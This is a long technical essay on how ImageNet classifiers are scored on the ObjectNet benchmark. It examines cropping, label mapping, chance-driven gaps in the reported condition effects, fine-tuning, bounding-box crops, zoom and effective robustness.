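To test an ImageNet classifier, researchers usually shrink each picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crop the central 224-by-224 square. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) scored several networks on ObjectNet this way in *ImageNet-Hard*. They describe ObjectNet's photographs as smartphone pictures with aspect ratios of 2:3 or 9:16. A 9:16 picture shrinks to 256 by 455 pixels, so the crop keeps only 43 percent of it. This usually does little harm because the object is near the middle.

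The code from *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (Borji, 2020) instead squeezes the whole photograph into a square. Nothing is cut off, but shapes are distorted, so a round plate in a 9:16 picture becomes an oval almost 1.8 times as long as it is wide.

Some testers average the network's outputs over ten crops: the centre, the four corners, and mirror images of all five. Taesiri and colleagues tried this old method of gaining a little accuracy on ImageNet with five ImageNet-trained networks. It raised their accuracy by 1.7 to 3.0 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.7 to 6.6 points on ObjectNet, probably because corner crops of a tall phone picture often miss the object. For ResNet-50, the change in cropping alone widened the gap between the ImageNet and ObjectNet scores by 8 points.

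### Translating the labels

ObjectNet's classes are ordinary household objects, while ImageNet's labels are often narrower. The mapping file in Borji's code links 104 of the 113 overlap classes to one ImageNet label each, six to two labels, and three (chairs, pens and skirts) to three, for a total of 125 labels. For a picture of a chair, a prediction of "barber chair", "folding chair" or "rocking chair" counts as correct, but ImageNet's benchmark has no label for a plain kitchen chair.

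Some ObjectNet classes are matched to ImageNet labels that don't quite fit. The only correct answer for a French press is "espresso maker", which is a different device. A classifier must also label a can of pop "pop bottle", a winter glove "mitten" and a sweater "sweatshirt". Part of the very low score for French presses may therefore come from the label rather than the photographs. This doesn't explain the results for pitchers and plates, which have labels that fit.

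Loose links also affect the comparison with ImageNet. ImageNet's pictures for this class show espresso makers, so the drop for French presses is measured between two kinds of object. A tester could report the score both with and without the loosest links. The average would change little, since one class in 113 can move it by at most 0.9 points, but the scores for single classes would be easier to interpret.

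How a program compares answers can also introduce mistakes. Borji's code checks whether the network's answer appears anywhere in the text of the accepted labels, so it counts "cup" as correct for a measuring cup and "plate" as correct for a plate rack. It also accepts "sunglass" for sunglasses, which seems fair because ImageNet has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses" as separate labels. Taesiri and colleagues removed both classes from their own test set because they often contain similar pictures.

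Comparing label numbers avoids accidental matches, but ImageNet's labels are numbered in more than one order. Borji's files include a table that converts the numbering used by PyTorch, a machine learning library, into another in which PyTorch's label 0 is number 355. Mixing up the two numberings will give an accuracy close to zero. The copies of ObjectNet on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, give the WordNet code of each matching ImageNet label, which doesn't depend on the order.

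### Which labels the classifier may choose from

An ImageNet-trained classifier gives a score to each of 1,000 labels, but only 125 of them can be correct for photographs in the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The tester can choose predictions from all 1,000 labels, as Borji's code does, or from only those 125.

As an example with invented scores, suppose a network is given a photograph of an open laptop on a bed and assigns 0.40 to "notebook computer", 0.20 to "quilt", 0.18 to "laptop" and 0.07 to "monitor". If the prediction is the highest-scoring of all 1,000 labels, it is "notebook computer", which counts as wrong because only "laptop" is mapped to the correct class. If only the overlap labels are considered, the prediction is "laptop", which is correct, because neither "notebook computer" nor "quilt" belongs to an overlap class.

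The smaller set of labels thus removes two kinds of error. One is calling a laptop a notebook, which is hardly a mistake. The other is naming the bedding instead of the object, which is a real failure for a household robot, but the test will miss it if "quilt" isn't among the allowed labels.

The next table extends the example to a whole test, again with invented numbers.

| Labels that compete | Accuracy on ImageNet, overlap classes | Accuracy on ObjectNet | Drop, in points |
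|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 74% | 30% | 44 |
| Only the 125 labels of the overlap classes | 84% | 38% | 46 |

The network's ObjectNet score rises from 30 to 38 percent without any change to the network. The drop stays about the same as long as both scores follow the same rule. But taking the ImageNet score from the first row and the ObjectNet score from the second gives a drop of 36 points, which is 8 to 10 points too small.

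With the smaller set, the tester also has to decide how to combine several labels for one class. Suppose a network gives 0.15 to "rocking chair", 0.15 to "folding chair" and 0.20 to "park bench". Adding up the scores within each class makes the prediction "chair", with 0.30, while taking the highest score in each class makes it "bench". Using the highest score guarantees that an answer that was correct among 1,000 labels stays correct among 125. Adding favours chairs, pens and skirts, because they have three labels each.

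Top-5 accuracy raises a similar problem. Three kinds of chair can fill three of a network's five guesses, so it matters whether the tester counts the first five labels or the first five classes. Guessing at random gives a top-5 accuracy of about 0.5 percent for a single label among 1,000 and 4.4 percent for a class among 113. Borji adds that top-5 accuracy can still underrate a network on cluttered scenes, since all five guesses may name things in the picture. A fairer measure would accept the name of any object in the photograph, but that requires a list of the objects in each photograph, and ObjectNet has only one label per image.

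Letting the classifier choose from all 1,000 labels is closer to real use, where the choice isn't narrowed to 113 classes in advance. The smaller set is better for testing whether a network can tell household objects apart. A tester can report both results with almost no extra work, because the network's scores for all 1,000 labels are already saved.

### Averaging over images or over classes

The overlap classes range in size from 55 photographs (plate racks) to 284 (envelopes). A network that recognised 20 percent of the plate racks and 60 percent of the envelopes would have an accuracy on these two classes of 54 percent averaged over images, but 40 percent averaged over classes. Borji's code averages over classes.

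Over all 113 classes, the two methods usually give similar results. The difference between them is

accuracy over images − accuracy over classes = r × s × a / n,

where n is the average number of images in a class, s is the standard deviation of that number, a is the standard deviation of accuracy between classes, and r is the correlation between a class's size and its accuracy. For ObjectNet as a whole, n is about 160 and s is 44. If accuracy varies between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points and the correlation is 0.2, the difference is 0.2 × 44 × 20 / 160, or 1.1 points. That is small next to a drop of 40 points, but it could reverse the order of two similar networks.

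ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for every label, so the choice matters there only for classes with more than one label. Chairs, for example, have three labels and 150 images, while hammers have one label and 50 images. The 125 labels have 6,250 images in total, so the ImageNet accuracy has a margin of error of a little over one percentage point.

### Why published scores disagree

The table shows the top-1 accuracies, in percent, that Taesiri and colleagues measured for five ImageNet-trained networks. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the picture into patches, here 32 by 32 pixels. The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 classes, so subtracting the other columns from it gives only a rough estimate of the drop.

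| Network | ImageNet, one crop | ObjectNet, one crop | ObjectNet, ten crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 | 14.2 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5 | 27.6 | 21.0 |
| VGG-16 | 71.4 | 28.3 | 21.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8 | 30.9 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 36.2 | 29.9 |

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by more than 5 points on ObjectNet. ImageNet accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine a network's ObjectNet accuracy, even among networks trained on the same images.

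In the original paper, Barbu and colleagues reported 29 percent accuracy for ResNet-152, 7 points below the table's figure for ResNet-50. ResNet-152 is a deeper network of the same design and is normally more accurate, so it should have scored higher. The most likely explanation is a difference in procedure.

One possible difference is the set of labels the classifiers could predict. Taesiri and colleagues calculated how often random guessing would succeed with 36 tries at each picture. They give 3.60 percent (36/1,000) for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 18.00 percent (36/200) for ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. For ObjectNet they give 31.85 percent, and 36/113 is 31.86 percent, which suggests that they limited the networks' predictions to the 113 overlap classes. This isn't proof, because the paper elsewhere gives ObjectNet 313 classes,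 and the team could have calculated the chance figure one way and scored its networks another. The original ObjectNet paper's main text gives the classes of the test photographs but not the labels the classifiers could predict. If Barbu and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, their scores would be lower for that reason alone.

Cropping is another possible explanation, since averaging over ten crops lowers ResNet-50's score to 29.9 percent, close to the original figure for ResNet-152. Without access to the original code, Borji tried to reproduce the original results on whole photographs and got even lower scores. He suggested that Barbu and colleagues might have averaged over several altered copies of each image, which he hadn't done. This is less convincing, at least for crops, because averaging over ten of them lowered ObjectNet scores. Borji's code also squeezes the photographs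 and chooses among all 1,000 labels, either of which could lower accuracy.

A network's name doesn't fully identify it either. In a separate experiment, Taesiri and colleagues tested three versions of ResNet-50 that differed in how the training images were altered. The standard version scored 35.9 percent on ObjectNet, and the other two scored 34.8 and 38.6 percent. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean even less, since the researchers saw other scores change slightly between versions of the same software.

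They also tested a method called MEMO, which briefly retrains the network on altered copies of each test photograph before classifying it. With the usual alterations, this raised the standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.9 to 38.4 percent. MEMO doesn't use the correct labels, but it adjusts the network's parameters using ObjectNet images. On a plain reading, ObjectNet's licence forbids adjusting parameters this way, so a tester should ask the dataset's makers first. Either way, MEMO scores should be listed separately from those of networks that stay fixed.

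A tester can catch many mistakes by scoring a well-known public network first. The standard ResNet-50 should probably get about 36 percent with one central crop and predictions limited to the overlap labels. A result near 1 percent, the rate expected from random guessing among 113 classes, suggests a mistake in the label numbers. A result near 30 percent suggests a mistake in the crop or the set of labels.

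### Percentage points and percent

The abstract of the original paper reports a "40-45% drop in performance", which has to mean percentage points. ResNet-152 scored 29 percent on ObjectNet. If it had lost 40 to 45 percent of its ImageNet accuracy, it would have started at 48 to 53 percent, below even AlexNet's 56 percent. A drop of 40 to 45 points means that it started at 69 to 74 percent and lost about 60 percent of its accuracy. Someone who reads the abstract as a relative loss would expect a classifier with 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet to get about 40 percent on ObjectNet, when the real figure is under 30.

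The choice of measure can also change which network looks better. The next table compares AlexNet with ResNet-50 using the one-crop scores from Taesiri and colleagues. The table only illustrates the arithmetic, because their ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes.

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 42 | 40 |
| Share of ImageNet accuracy lost | 75% | 52% |
| Errors on ObjectNet, as a multiple of errors on ImageNet | 2.0 | 2.6 |

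The two networks' accuracy drops by almost the same number of percentage points. ResNet-50 loses a much smaller share of its accuracy, but its errors grow by a larger factor because it makes fewer errors on ImageNet.

Each measure also has a limit that depends on the starting score. A network with 56 percent accuracy can't drop by more than 56 points, and its errors can't grow to more than 2.3 times their original number. The accuracy drop in points is the usual measure for ObjectNet, but it isn't enough on its own. A network that got 45 percent on ImageNet and 5 percent on ObjectNet would drop 40 points, the same as one that got 95 and 55 percent, but only the second would be useful. Publishing both accuracies lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

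### What a reported score should state

A reader can interpret an ObjectNet score, and another team can repeat it, if the report gives:

- the exact version of the network, including its training images, and whether its parameters changed during the test
- the copy of ObjectNet and the number of border pixels removed
- the resizing method, the size and position of the crop, and the number of crops per photograph
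- the mapping from ImageNet labels to ObjectNet classes, and how the tester combined several labels for one class
- whether all 1,000 labels competed or only those of the overlap classes
- the number of classes and photographs, and whether the average is over photographs or classes
- whether the score is top-1 or top-5 accuracy
- the ImageNet accuracy for the same classes, labels and cropping method, with the drop in percentage points
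- the accuracy for each class, at least in an appendix
- how many versions of the network the team tried on ObjectNet before choosing this one

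## Finding out what causes the drop

A developer can't tell from a 40-point drop whether a classifier needs more training pictures of toppled objects, a program that finds and crops the object first, or only a better label mapping. Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to ObjectNet's controls for room, rotation and viewpoint. Later researchers found that cropping and framing also matter a good deal.

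### The case for rooms, rotations and viewpoints

ResNet-152 had a top-1 accuracy of 29 percent on ObjectNet, and Barbu and colleagues measured how its accuracy varied by room, rotation and viewpoint. For each overlap class, they calculated the accuracy in each of the four rooms and ranked the rooms from best to worst. They then averaged the accuracies at each rank across all the classes. Average accuracy was 15 percentage points higher in the best rooms than in the worst. The same method gave a gap of 20 points for rotations and 15 for viewpoints.

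Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each class because the best room can depend on the object. A classifier might recognise plates most easily in kitchens and pillows in bedrooms. Averaging each room's accuracy over all classes would hide both effects. They argue that if classifiers were robust to the room, accuracy would differ little between the best-ranked room and the worst.

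They also report that accuracy is "mostly restored" to the level of ImageNet if they keep only the better-performing conditions. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, they say that classifiers did as well as people on a subset of ObjectNet with the same biases as ImageNet. The reply doesn't give the subset's size or the accuracy on it. The claim is probably about top-5 accuracy, because ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is only about 70 percent.

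Barbu and colleagues write that they chose the conditions by how well the classifier did, so this experiment doesn't rule out something else, such as lighting, as the main cause of the drop. One of the NeurIPS (2019) reviewers called it a nice experiment and thought it did rule that out. The reviewer's conclusion would follow if Barbu and colleagues had chosen the conditions without looking at the classifier's answers.

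### How ranking turns chance into a gap

Suppose the room has no effect on a classifier's predictions, and the classifier recognises about 29 percent of the objects in every class. The table shows how many of 41 photographs in each room it might classify correctly. All the numbers are invented.

| Class | Kitchen | Living room | Bedroom | Washroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 15 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
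| Hammer | 11 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Pillow | 9 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Teapot | 12 | 11 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |

No room is better overall, since the totals are equal, but in each class the best room has 15 correct answers and the worst has 9. Ranking the rooms within each class and then averaging gives 37 percent for the best rooms and 22 percent for the worst, a gap of 15 points. The counts differ only by chance, and the gap appears because ranking groups the highest counts together and the lowest counts together.

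The size of this effect in ObjectNet can be estimated from the number of photographs. The estimate below doesn't come from the paper. If a classifier's true accuracy in a class is p and each condition has n photographs, the expected gap between the best and worst of k conditions is about

d × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where the square root is the standard error of one accuracy and d is the average distance, in standard errors, between the highest and lowest of k random values. For a normal distribution, d is 1.69 for three values, 2.06 for four and 2.53 for six.

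By Borji's count, the overlap classes have 164.4 photographs on average, or about 41 per room. With p = 0.29, the standard error is √(0.29 × 0.71 / 41), or 7.1 points. Multiplying by 2.06 gives an expected gap of about 15 points, the same as the gap Barbu and colleagues report for rooms. The table repeats the calculation for the other controls. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of rotation groups, so the six used here are only an example.

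| Control | Photographs per class and condition | Standard error, in points | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint (3) | 55 | 6.1 | 10 | 15 |
| Room (4) | 41 | 7.1 | 15 | 15 |
| Rotation (6 groups) | 27 | 8.7 | 22 | 20 |

The reported rotation gap can't be the difference between the best and worst of all 50 rotations, because chance alone would make that difference about 90 points. Each rotation has about three photographs per class, so a class with 29 percent accuracy would nearly always have a rotation with no correct answers and would usually have one with all correct answers. Barbu and colleagues warn that some rotations are missing from some classes, so the lower-ranked groups contain few images.

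These estimates are somewhat high, because accuracy differs between classes and chance matters less when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent. For a class with 5 percent accuracy, such as French presses, the gap expected from chance between rooms is about 7 points. If class accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap expected from chance falls to about 13 points for rooms and 9 for viewpoints. But repeated photographs of the same object or home make the chance gap larger.

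Subtracting the chance gap from the reported one would understate the real differences, because independent sources of variation combine as squares. If the real differences are also roughly normal, then

real gap ≈ √(reported gap² − chance gap²).

For viewpoints, this gives √(15² − 9²) = 12 points with the lower chance estimate and 11 with the higher. For rooms, it gives 7 or 8 points with the lower estimate and only about 3 with the higher. These results are very approximate because the reported gaps are round numbers, but they suggest that viewpoint has a real effect on ResNet-152, while the effect of the room could be small. Correcting the rotation figure would require knowing the groups.

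The main text describes no correction for chance and gives no margins of error for the gaps. Anyone planning to rely on the gaps should check the paper's supplement for a correction.

### Choosing the best conditions

Keeping only the best conditions has the same problem, which gets worse when several controls are combined. A typical overlap class has about 14 photographs for each of the 12 combinations of room and viewpoint. Even if neither control had any effect, choosing the best combination for each class would raise accuracy from 29 percent to nearly 50. Adding rotation leaves an average of less than one photograph per combination. Choosing the best combination could then give 100 percent accuracy in any class where the classifier got at least one photograph right.

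Eliminating the three reported gaps would also not restore ImageNet's accuracy if their effects simply add. Each gap runs from the worst condition to the best, but the 29 percent is an average over all conditions. Moving from the average to the best condition gains about half of each gap, or 7.5 + 10 + 7.5 = 25 points. That would bring ResNet-152 to 54 percent, compared with around 70 percent on ImageNet. Accuracy could rise further if the controls reinforce one another, for instance if an unusual viewpoint lowers accuracy more when the object is upside down. If each improvement multiplied the accuracy instead of adding to it, the result would be about 62 percent. All of these figures still include the gains from chance.

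The ranked gaps can't show how much of ObjectNet's drop comes from each control, but the controls may still matter. Xiao and colleagues found a real effect of backgrounds by pasting objects onto different ones, without ranking anything afterwards.

### Better tests of the controls

A better test needs no new photographs, only a classifier's saved answers and ObjectNet's record of the conditions. The simplest version lists the conditions in the same order for every class. The overlap classes have about 4,640 photographs per room, so chance would produce a gap of only about 1.4 points between the best and worst of four rooms. A gap of 5 points would be convincing evidence of an effect.

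A fixed order of rooms would miss effects that differ between classes, such as the effect of a kitchen on plates or a bedroom on pillows. A researcher can avoid this by ordering the rooms separately for each class before looking at the classifier's answers, for example by having people count how often each room appears in ImageNet's pictures of that class. This would also test the explanation more directly, because the drop is supposed to come from showing objects in ways that are unusual in ImageNet.

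Another option is to rank the conditions on half of the photographs and measure accuracy on the other half. A kitchen that came first by luck in one half has no advantage in the other, so the expected gap is zero if the room doesn't matter. All of a worker's photographs should go into the same half, because an easy mug that appears in both halves could make its room look better in both. The method tends to underestimate real effects, since a ranking based on about 20 photographs per room will often be wrong. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this tendency.

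The researcher can also keep the original method and measure how large a gap chance alone produces, by shuffling the room labels among the photographs of each class, ranking the rooms again, and recording the gap. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often shuffled labels produce a gap of 15 points or more. The reported gap is weak evidence if that happens in 300 of the repetitions, but chance is a poor explanation for it if that never happens.

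ObjectNet is well suited to such tests because the app assigned the conditions at random. If classifiers do worse in washrooms, it's probably not because the objects photographed there are harder, though rejecting some photographs may have changed the mix of objects in each room somewhat. But all four rooms are in ordinary homes, while ImageNet also has products on plain backgrounds and objects in shops or outdoors. Comparing kitchens with bedrooms can't measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when those other settings are missing.

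### The fine-tuning test

ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in its cameras, lighting and objects as well as its controls. To find out whether classifiers only needed to adapt to such differences, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to ObjectNet's licence and fine-tuned ResNet-152 on between 1 and 64 of its photographs per class. The table shows the top-1 accuracies they reported.

| Training photographs per class | 113 overlap classes | All 313 classes |
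|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | not applicable |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Training on eight images per class raised accuracy on ObjectNet's overlap classes by only 10 points, compared with an average of about 37 points in a survey of 11 other datasets. Barbu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from ObjectNet's controls, because seeing images from the dataset didn't help the classifier much.

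The comparison is not quite fair because the networks had different starting points. The survey's baseline seems to be a network trained on one image per class, so it had a lot to gain from seven more. The network tested on ObjectNet had already trained on hundreds of ImageNet pictures of each overlap class. The paper gives no starting accuracy for the full set of 313 classes, so the gain there is unknown. A better comparison would use ordinary web photographs of the same 313 classes. If a network trained on 64 of these per class scored far above 31 percent on new web photographs, the classes themselves couldn't be the reason for the low ObjectNet score.

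More importantly, Barbu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers that describe its features, and the last layer combines these numbers into a score for each class. Retraining the last layer can change how much each feature counts, but it can't add new features. If the earlier layers produce nearly the same numbers for an upside-down teapot and a crumpled T-shirt, no last layer can reliably tell them apart.

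The experiment is therefore good evidence that features learned from ImageNet are not enough for ObjectNet. It doesn't support the claim, made in the reply to the reviewers, that "data alone will not fix these problems". Retraining every layer, or training on many more photographs of objects in unusual positions, might work much better. The licence prevents other researchers from checking this on ObjectNet.

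According to the reply, each doubling of the training photographs added about 2 points. In the table, the overlap classes gained 6 points from 8 to 16 photographs and then about 2.5 per doubling. At that rate, getting from 50 to 70 percent would take eight more doublings, or about 16,000 photographs per class. No one could collect that many with ObjectNet's method at a reasonable cost. But the estimate applies only to retraining the last layer, and such trends rarely continue over eight doublings.

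The 21-point gain from 64 photographs per class is also about half of the original drop, so retraining recovers more than the conclusion suggests. Some of the gain may be unrelated to unusual positions. A retrained last layer can learn ObjectNet's own classes, so a French press no longer has to count as an espresso maker. It may also have fewer labels to choose from than the 1,000 in ImageNet. A researcher could measure these effects by retraining the last layer on ImageNet's pictures of the overlap classes and testing it on ObjectNet. Any gain would then come from the labels, because the network would have seen no new kind of photograph.

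The fine-tuned scores may also be too high. If the training and test images both included photographs by the same worker, the network could have been tested on a mug it was trained on. Barbu and colleagues don't say in the main text whether they kept each worker's photographs in only one of the two sets. A collector who runs this test on a new dataset should do that, and should report results both for retraining only the last layer and for retraining the whole network.

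### Cropping to the object

Borji argues that the original test mixed two tasks, recognising an object and finding it in a scene. ImageNet's pictures often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet's usually include other things, so a classifier may fail because it names one of those instead or because the right object is small.

To separate the tasks, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the overlap classes. When several objects of the same class were close together, such as chairs around a table, he tried to include them all. He then gave six ImageNet-trained networks only the contents of the boxes. Three of them (AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) had been in the original test, and they scored 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results. In Borji's own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher with the boxes than with whole photographs. Accuracy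 on bananas rose from 26.88 to 70.3 percent.

The gain over a standard test is probably closer to 10 or 15 points, although that comparison mixes two teams' procedures. The larger gain comes from using the same code for both measurements, which would normally make it the better estimate, but Borji's code scored unusually low on whole photographs. This is perhaps partly because it squeezes them into a square, whereas a standard test uses a central crop, which already removes more than half of a tall phone picture.

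If boxes recover 10 to 15 points of a 40-to-45-point drop, 25 to 35 points remain. Even assuming a gain of 30 points over the original results, Borji expects a gap of at least 15. He agrees with Barbu and colleagues that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet.

These estimates are still biased towards the cropping explanation, because Borji cropped the ObjectNet photographs but not the ImageNet ones, and cropping could help on ImageNet too. Suppose cropping raises a network's accuracy from 29 to 42 percent on ObjectNet and from 72 to 77 percent on ImageNet. The accuracy drop between the datasets then shrinks from 43 to 35 points, so cropping explains 8 points of it, not 13. Many ImageNet pictures come with boxes marking the objects, so this would be easy to check.

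Cropping to a box also removes other objects and most of the room, centres the object and makes it larger. Fatima and colleagues found that an object's size has a big effect on accuracy even when its original background is kept, so some of the gain from boxes may be due to size. To tell the effects apart, a tester could leave the object at its original size and cover everything outside the box in grey. The grey area could itself confuse the network, so the tester would need to do the same to ImageNet's pictures for comparison.

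In a separate experiment with ten classes from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, Borji trained one network on whole pictures, another on boxes, and a third on objects cut out along their outlines. Tested on the same kind of picture they had trained on, the networks reached accuracies of 66.9, 78 and 80.3 percent, respectively. The benefit of boxes therefore doesn't depend on a mismatch between training and testing. With only 300 test pictures, the small advantage of outlines over boxes could easily be chance.

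*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a paper on training networks with very large image collections, also tested its models on objects cropped using boxes. It reports much the same pattern of improvement between models on the cropped objects as on whole photographs, so better framing didn't remove the differences between the models.

Whether to measure accuracy with boxes depends on the product. If a robot first finds every object and then classifies each one separately, accuracy with boxes is more relevant, though the robot's own boxes will be less accurate than hand-drawn ones. For a program that labels whole pictures, the lower score, measured without boxes, is the right one to use.

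### How cluttered the photographs are

Borji's explanation assumes that ObjectNet has more clutter than ImageNet. He acknowledged in an early version of his analysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), that he hadn't measured this. Taesiri and colleagues later did, using a model that can detect 1,203 kinds of object. In the classes the two datasets share, they found more objects in ObjectNet's pictures than in ImageNet's.

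The difference seems to be small. At the model's two confidence settings, the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) were 0.018 and 0.037. For the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, the same test against ImageNet gave values below 10⁻²³⁰. ObjectNet's overlap classes have thousands of photographs, enough for even a slight difference to give p-values much lower than 0.018. So the number of objects alone is unlikely to explain much of the drop. But the model may have missed some objects in strange positions, and a count doesn't measure their size.

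### Centre bias and zoom

Taesiri and colleagues also studied which part of a picture a classifier needs to label it correctly. They divided each picture into a three-by-three grid and cropped a square around the centre of each cell at 36 zoom levels, which gave 324 crops per picture. For each of the nine positions, they counted the pictures that ResNet-50 labelled correctly at one or more zoom levels.

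The worst position was about 23 points below the centre on ObjectNet, but only about 1 to 5 points below it on ImageNet. Taesiri and colleagues call the ObjectNet gap a strong centre bias and link it to the tall shape of phone photographs. The geometry makes this plausible. At the standard size of 256 by 455 pixels, the crops in the top row of a 9:16 photograph end about 40 pixels above the middle. In a 4:3 photograph of the same width or height, the outer crops reach almost exactly to the middle. An object in the centre is therefore partly visible in the outer crops of a 4:3 photograph but may be missing from those of a phone photograph.

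The centre bias doesn't cause the accuracy drop, because the standard test uses the centre of the picture, where ObjectNet's objects usually are. But the bias means a new network could score higher by giving more weight to the middle of the picture, without getting any better at recognising upside-down chairs. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained networks they tested, but lowered that of CLIP, which seems to rely on some of the surroundings.

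The largest gains came from ideal zooming, which counts a picture as correct if the network gets any of its crops right. The next table gives the results for ResNet-50 and the success rate of random guessing, both in percent. The third row uses the 36 crops that together yielded the most correct pictures. The guessing rates assume 1,000 labels for ImageNet and 113 for ObjectNet.

| What counts as correct | ImageNet | Guessing | ObjectNet | Guessing |
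|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central crop | 75.8 | 0.1 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Average over zoomed-in crops | 77.3 | 0.1 | 34.2 | 0.9 |
| Any of 36 selected crops | 94.5 | 4 | 69.6 | 27 |
| Any of 324 crops | 96.8 | 28 | 76.8 | 94 |

Someone guessing at random 324 times from 113 labels would pick the correct one at least once 94 percent of the time, since 1 − (112/113)³²⁴ = 0.94. Taesiri and colleagues instead multiply the number of tries by the chance of success, which gives 100 percent. ResNet-50 scores 76.8 percent, lower than random guessing, because it tends to repeat the same wrong answer on similar crops. That score therefore can't be the share of ObjectNet that the network would recognise if the objects were well framed.

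The row with 36 crops is more informative, but guessing still helps much more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Without a correction, ideal zooming reduces the gap between the two datasets from about 40 points to 25. A rough correction assumes that the network truly recognises a share t of the pictures and guesses on the rest. With a guessing rate g, the score is t + (1 − t)g, so

t = (score − g) / (1 − g).

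This gives about 94 percent for ImageNet and 58 percent for ObjectNet, a gap of 36 points. By this estimate, better framing explains only about 4 points of the drop, down from 15 before the correction. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, because a network's wrong answers aren't random guesses. Choosing the crops by their success on the same pictures also lets luck affect the result, as it did when Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms.

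In practice, nobody knows in advance which crop will give the right answer. Averaging ResNet-50's outputs over zoomed-in crops lowered its ObjectNet accuracy by 2 points, but doing the same for ViT-B/32, the vision transformer, raised its accuracy from 30.9 to 33.9 percent. Taesiri and colleagues also tried random zooms in MEMO, the method that briefly retrains a network on each test picture, and raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.9 to 38.9 percent. These 3-point gains are useful, but far smaller than the 33 or 41 points that seem possible with ideal crops.

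### Unfamiliar objects, cameras and labels

While drawing the boxes, Borji noticed problems that neither the controls nor clutter can explain. Some objects, including a helmet and an orange, looked very different from the usual examples of their class. Hands covered parts of socks and shovels, a printer was in dim light, and a fan looked different because it was moving. He could identify one pet food container only by reading its label. Some of the dataset's labels were wrong, and some pictures were hard even for people to recognize.

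Cameras could also contribute to the drop. Borji added 14 kinds of artificial distortion, such as noise and blur, to 1,130 ObjectNet photographs. At the middle of three strengths, some distortions brought top-1 accuracy below 20 percent. Poor image quality can therefore lower accuracy a lot, but this test doesn't show how poor the quality of ObjectNet's original photographs is. A tester could estimate that by measuring the blur and brightness of each photograph and comparing accuracy on the better and worse ones within each class.

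Nobody has counted how often most of these problems occur. One person could label a random sample of 400 wrong answers in a day or two, noting whether the object is small, covered, blurred, unusual in shape or wrongly labelled. If 80 of the 400 showed a certain problem, its share of all errors would probably be between 16 and 24 percent. The same person would also need to label a sample of correct answers, because a problem that is equally common among them is unlikely to be the cause.

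### Separating the causes

The gains from different fixes can't just be added together. Suppose cropping the photographs raises accuracy by 12 points and turning every object upright raises it by 15. Doing both could raise it by only 20 points if many of the same pictures benefit from either change, or by 35 if many small, toppled objects need both. A tester therefore has to measure accuracy with neither change, with each change alone, and with both together.

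ObjectNet already allows a version of this test. About one photograph in 50 should show an upright object, or around 370 in the overlap classes. Using Borji's boxes, a tester could compare upright objects with the rest, both cropped and uncropped, and compare the cropped upright objects with cropped pictures from ImageNet. The margin of error for 370 photographs is about 5 points. If ResNet-152 got 65 percent of the upright objects right without cropping, rotation would be a major cause of the drop, but if it got 35 percent, most of the drop would have to come from something else. The tester should leave out things like hammers that have no natural upright position, and check the other photographs by eye, since workers didn't always turn the objects accurately.

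*SI-Score* (2021) uses synthetic pictures to study the effects of an object's location, rotation and size separately. As with other synthetic images, the results may not carry over to real photographs.

Someone collecting a new dataset could get some of the same control with real objects by asking each worker for two photographs. The worker would photograph a mug upright on the kitchen counter from the side, then photograph the same mug in a room, rotation and viewpoint that the app chose at random. The object, phone and label would be the same in both, so they couldn't explain a difference in average accuracy between the two sets. With 1,000 such pairs, and a classifier that gets exactly one photograph right in 40 percent of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points. To find out whether room, rotation or viewpoint matters most, the collector could change only one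 of them in some of the pairs.

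## Judging whether newer models have closed the gap

The standard ResNet-50 recognises 36 percent of ObjectNet's photographs in the overlap classes, and the best models of 2025 recognise 88 percent. Part of that rise is expected because the newer models are also more accurate on ImageNet, and a model that recognises more objects in general will also recognise more objects lying on their sides. To find out whether a model relies less on the habits of web photographers, a tester has to separate that reduced reliance from the general improvement in accuracy.

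### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers on ImageNet and other test sets, including ObjectNet. For the 78 ordinary ImageNet-trained classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet images of the classes the two datasets share closely predicted accuracy on ObjectNet, with an r² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

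A higher ObjectNet score can therefore just mean a better classifier. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model gets 80 percent on the standard test and 75 percent on the shifted one, while another gets 90 and 76 percent. The second is more accurate on both, but the first loses far less and is the more robust of the two. To measure this, they define effective robustness as

ρ = A − β(x),

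where x is the model's accuracy on the standard test, A is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary classifiers with the same x would have.

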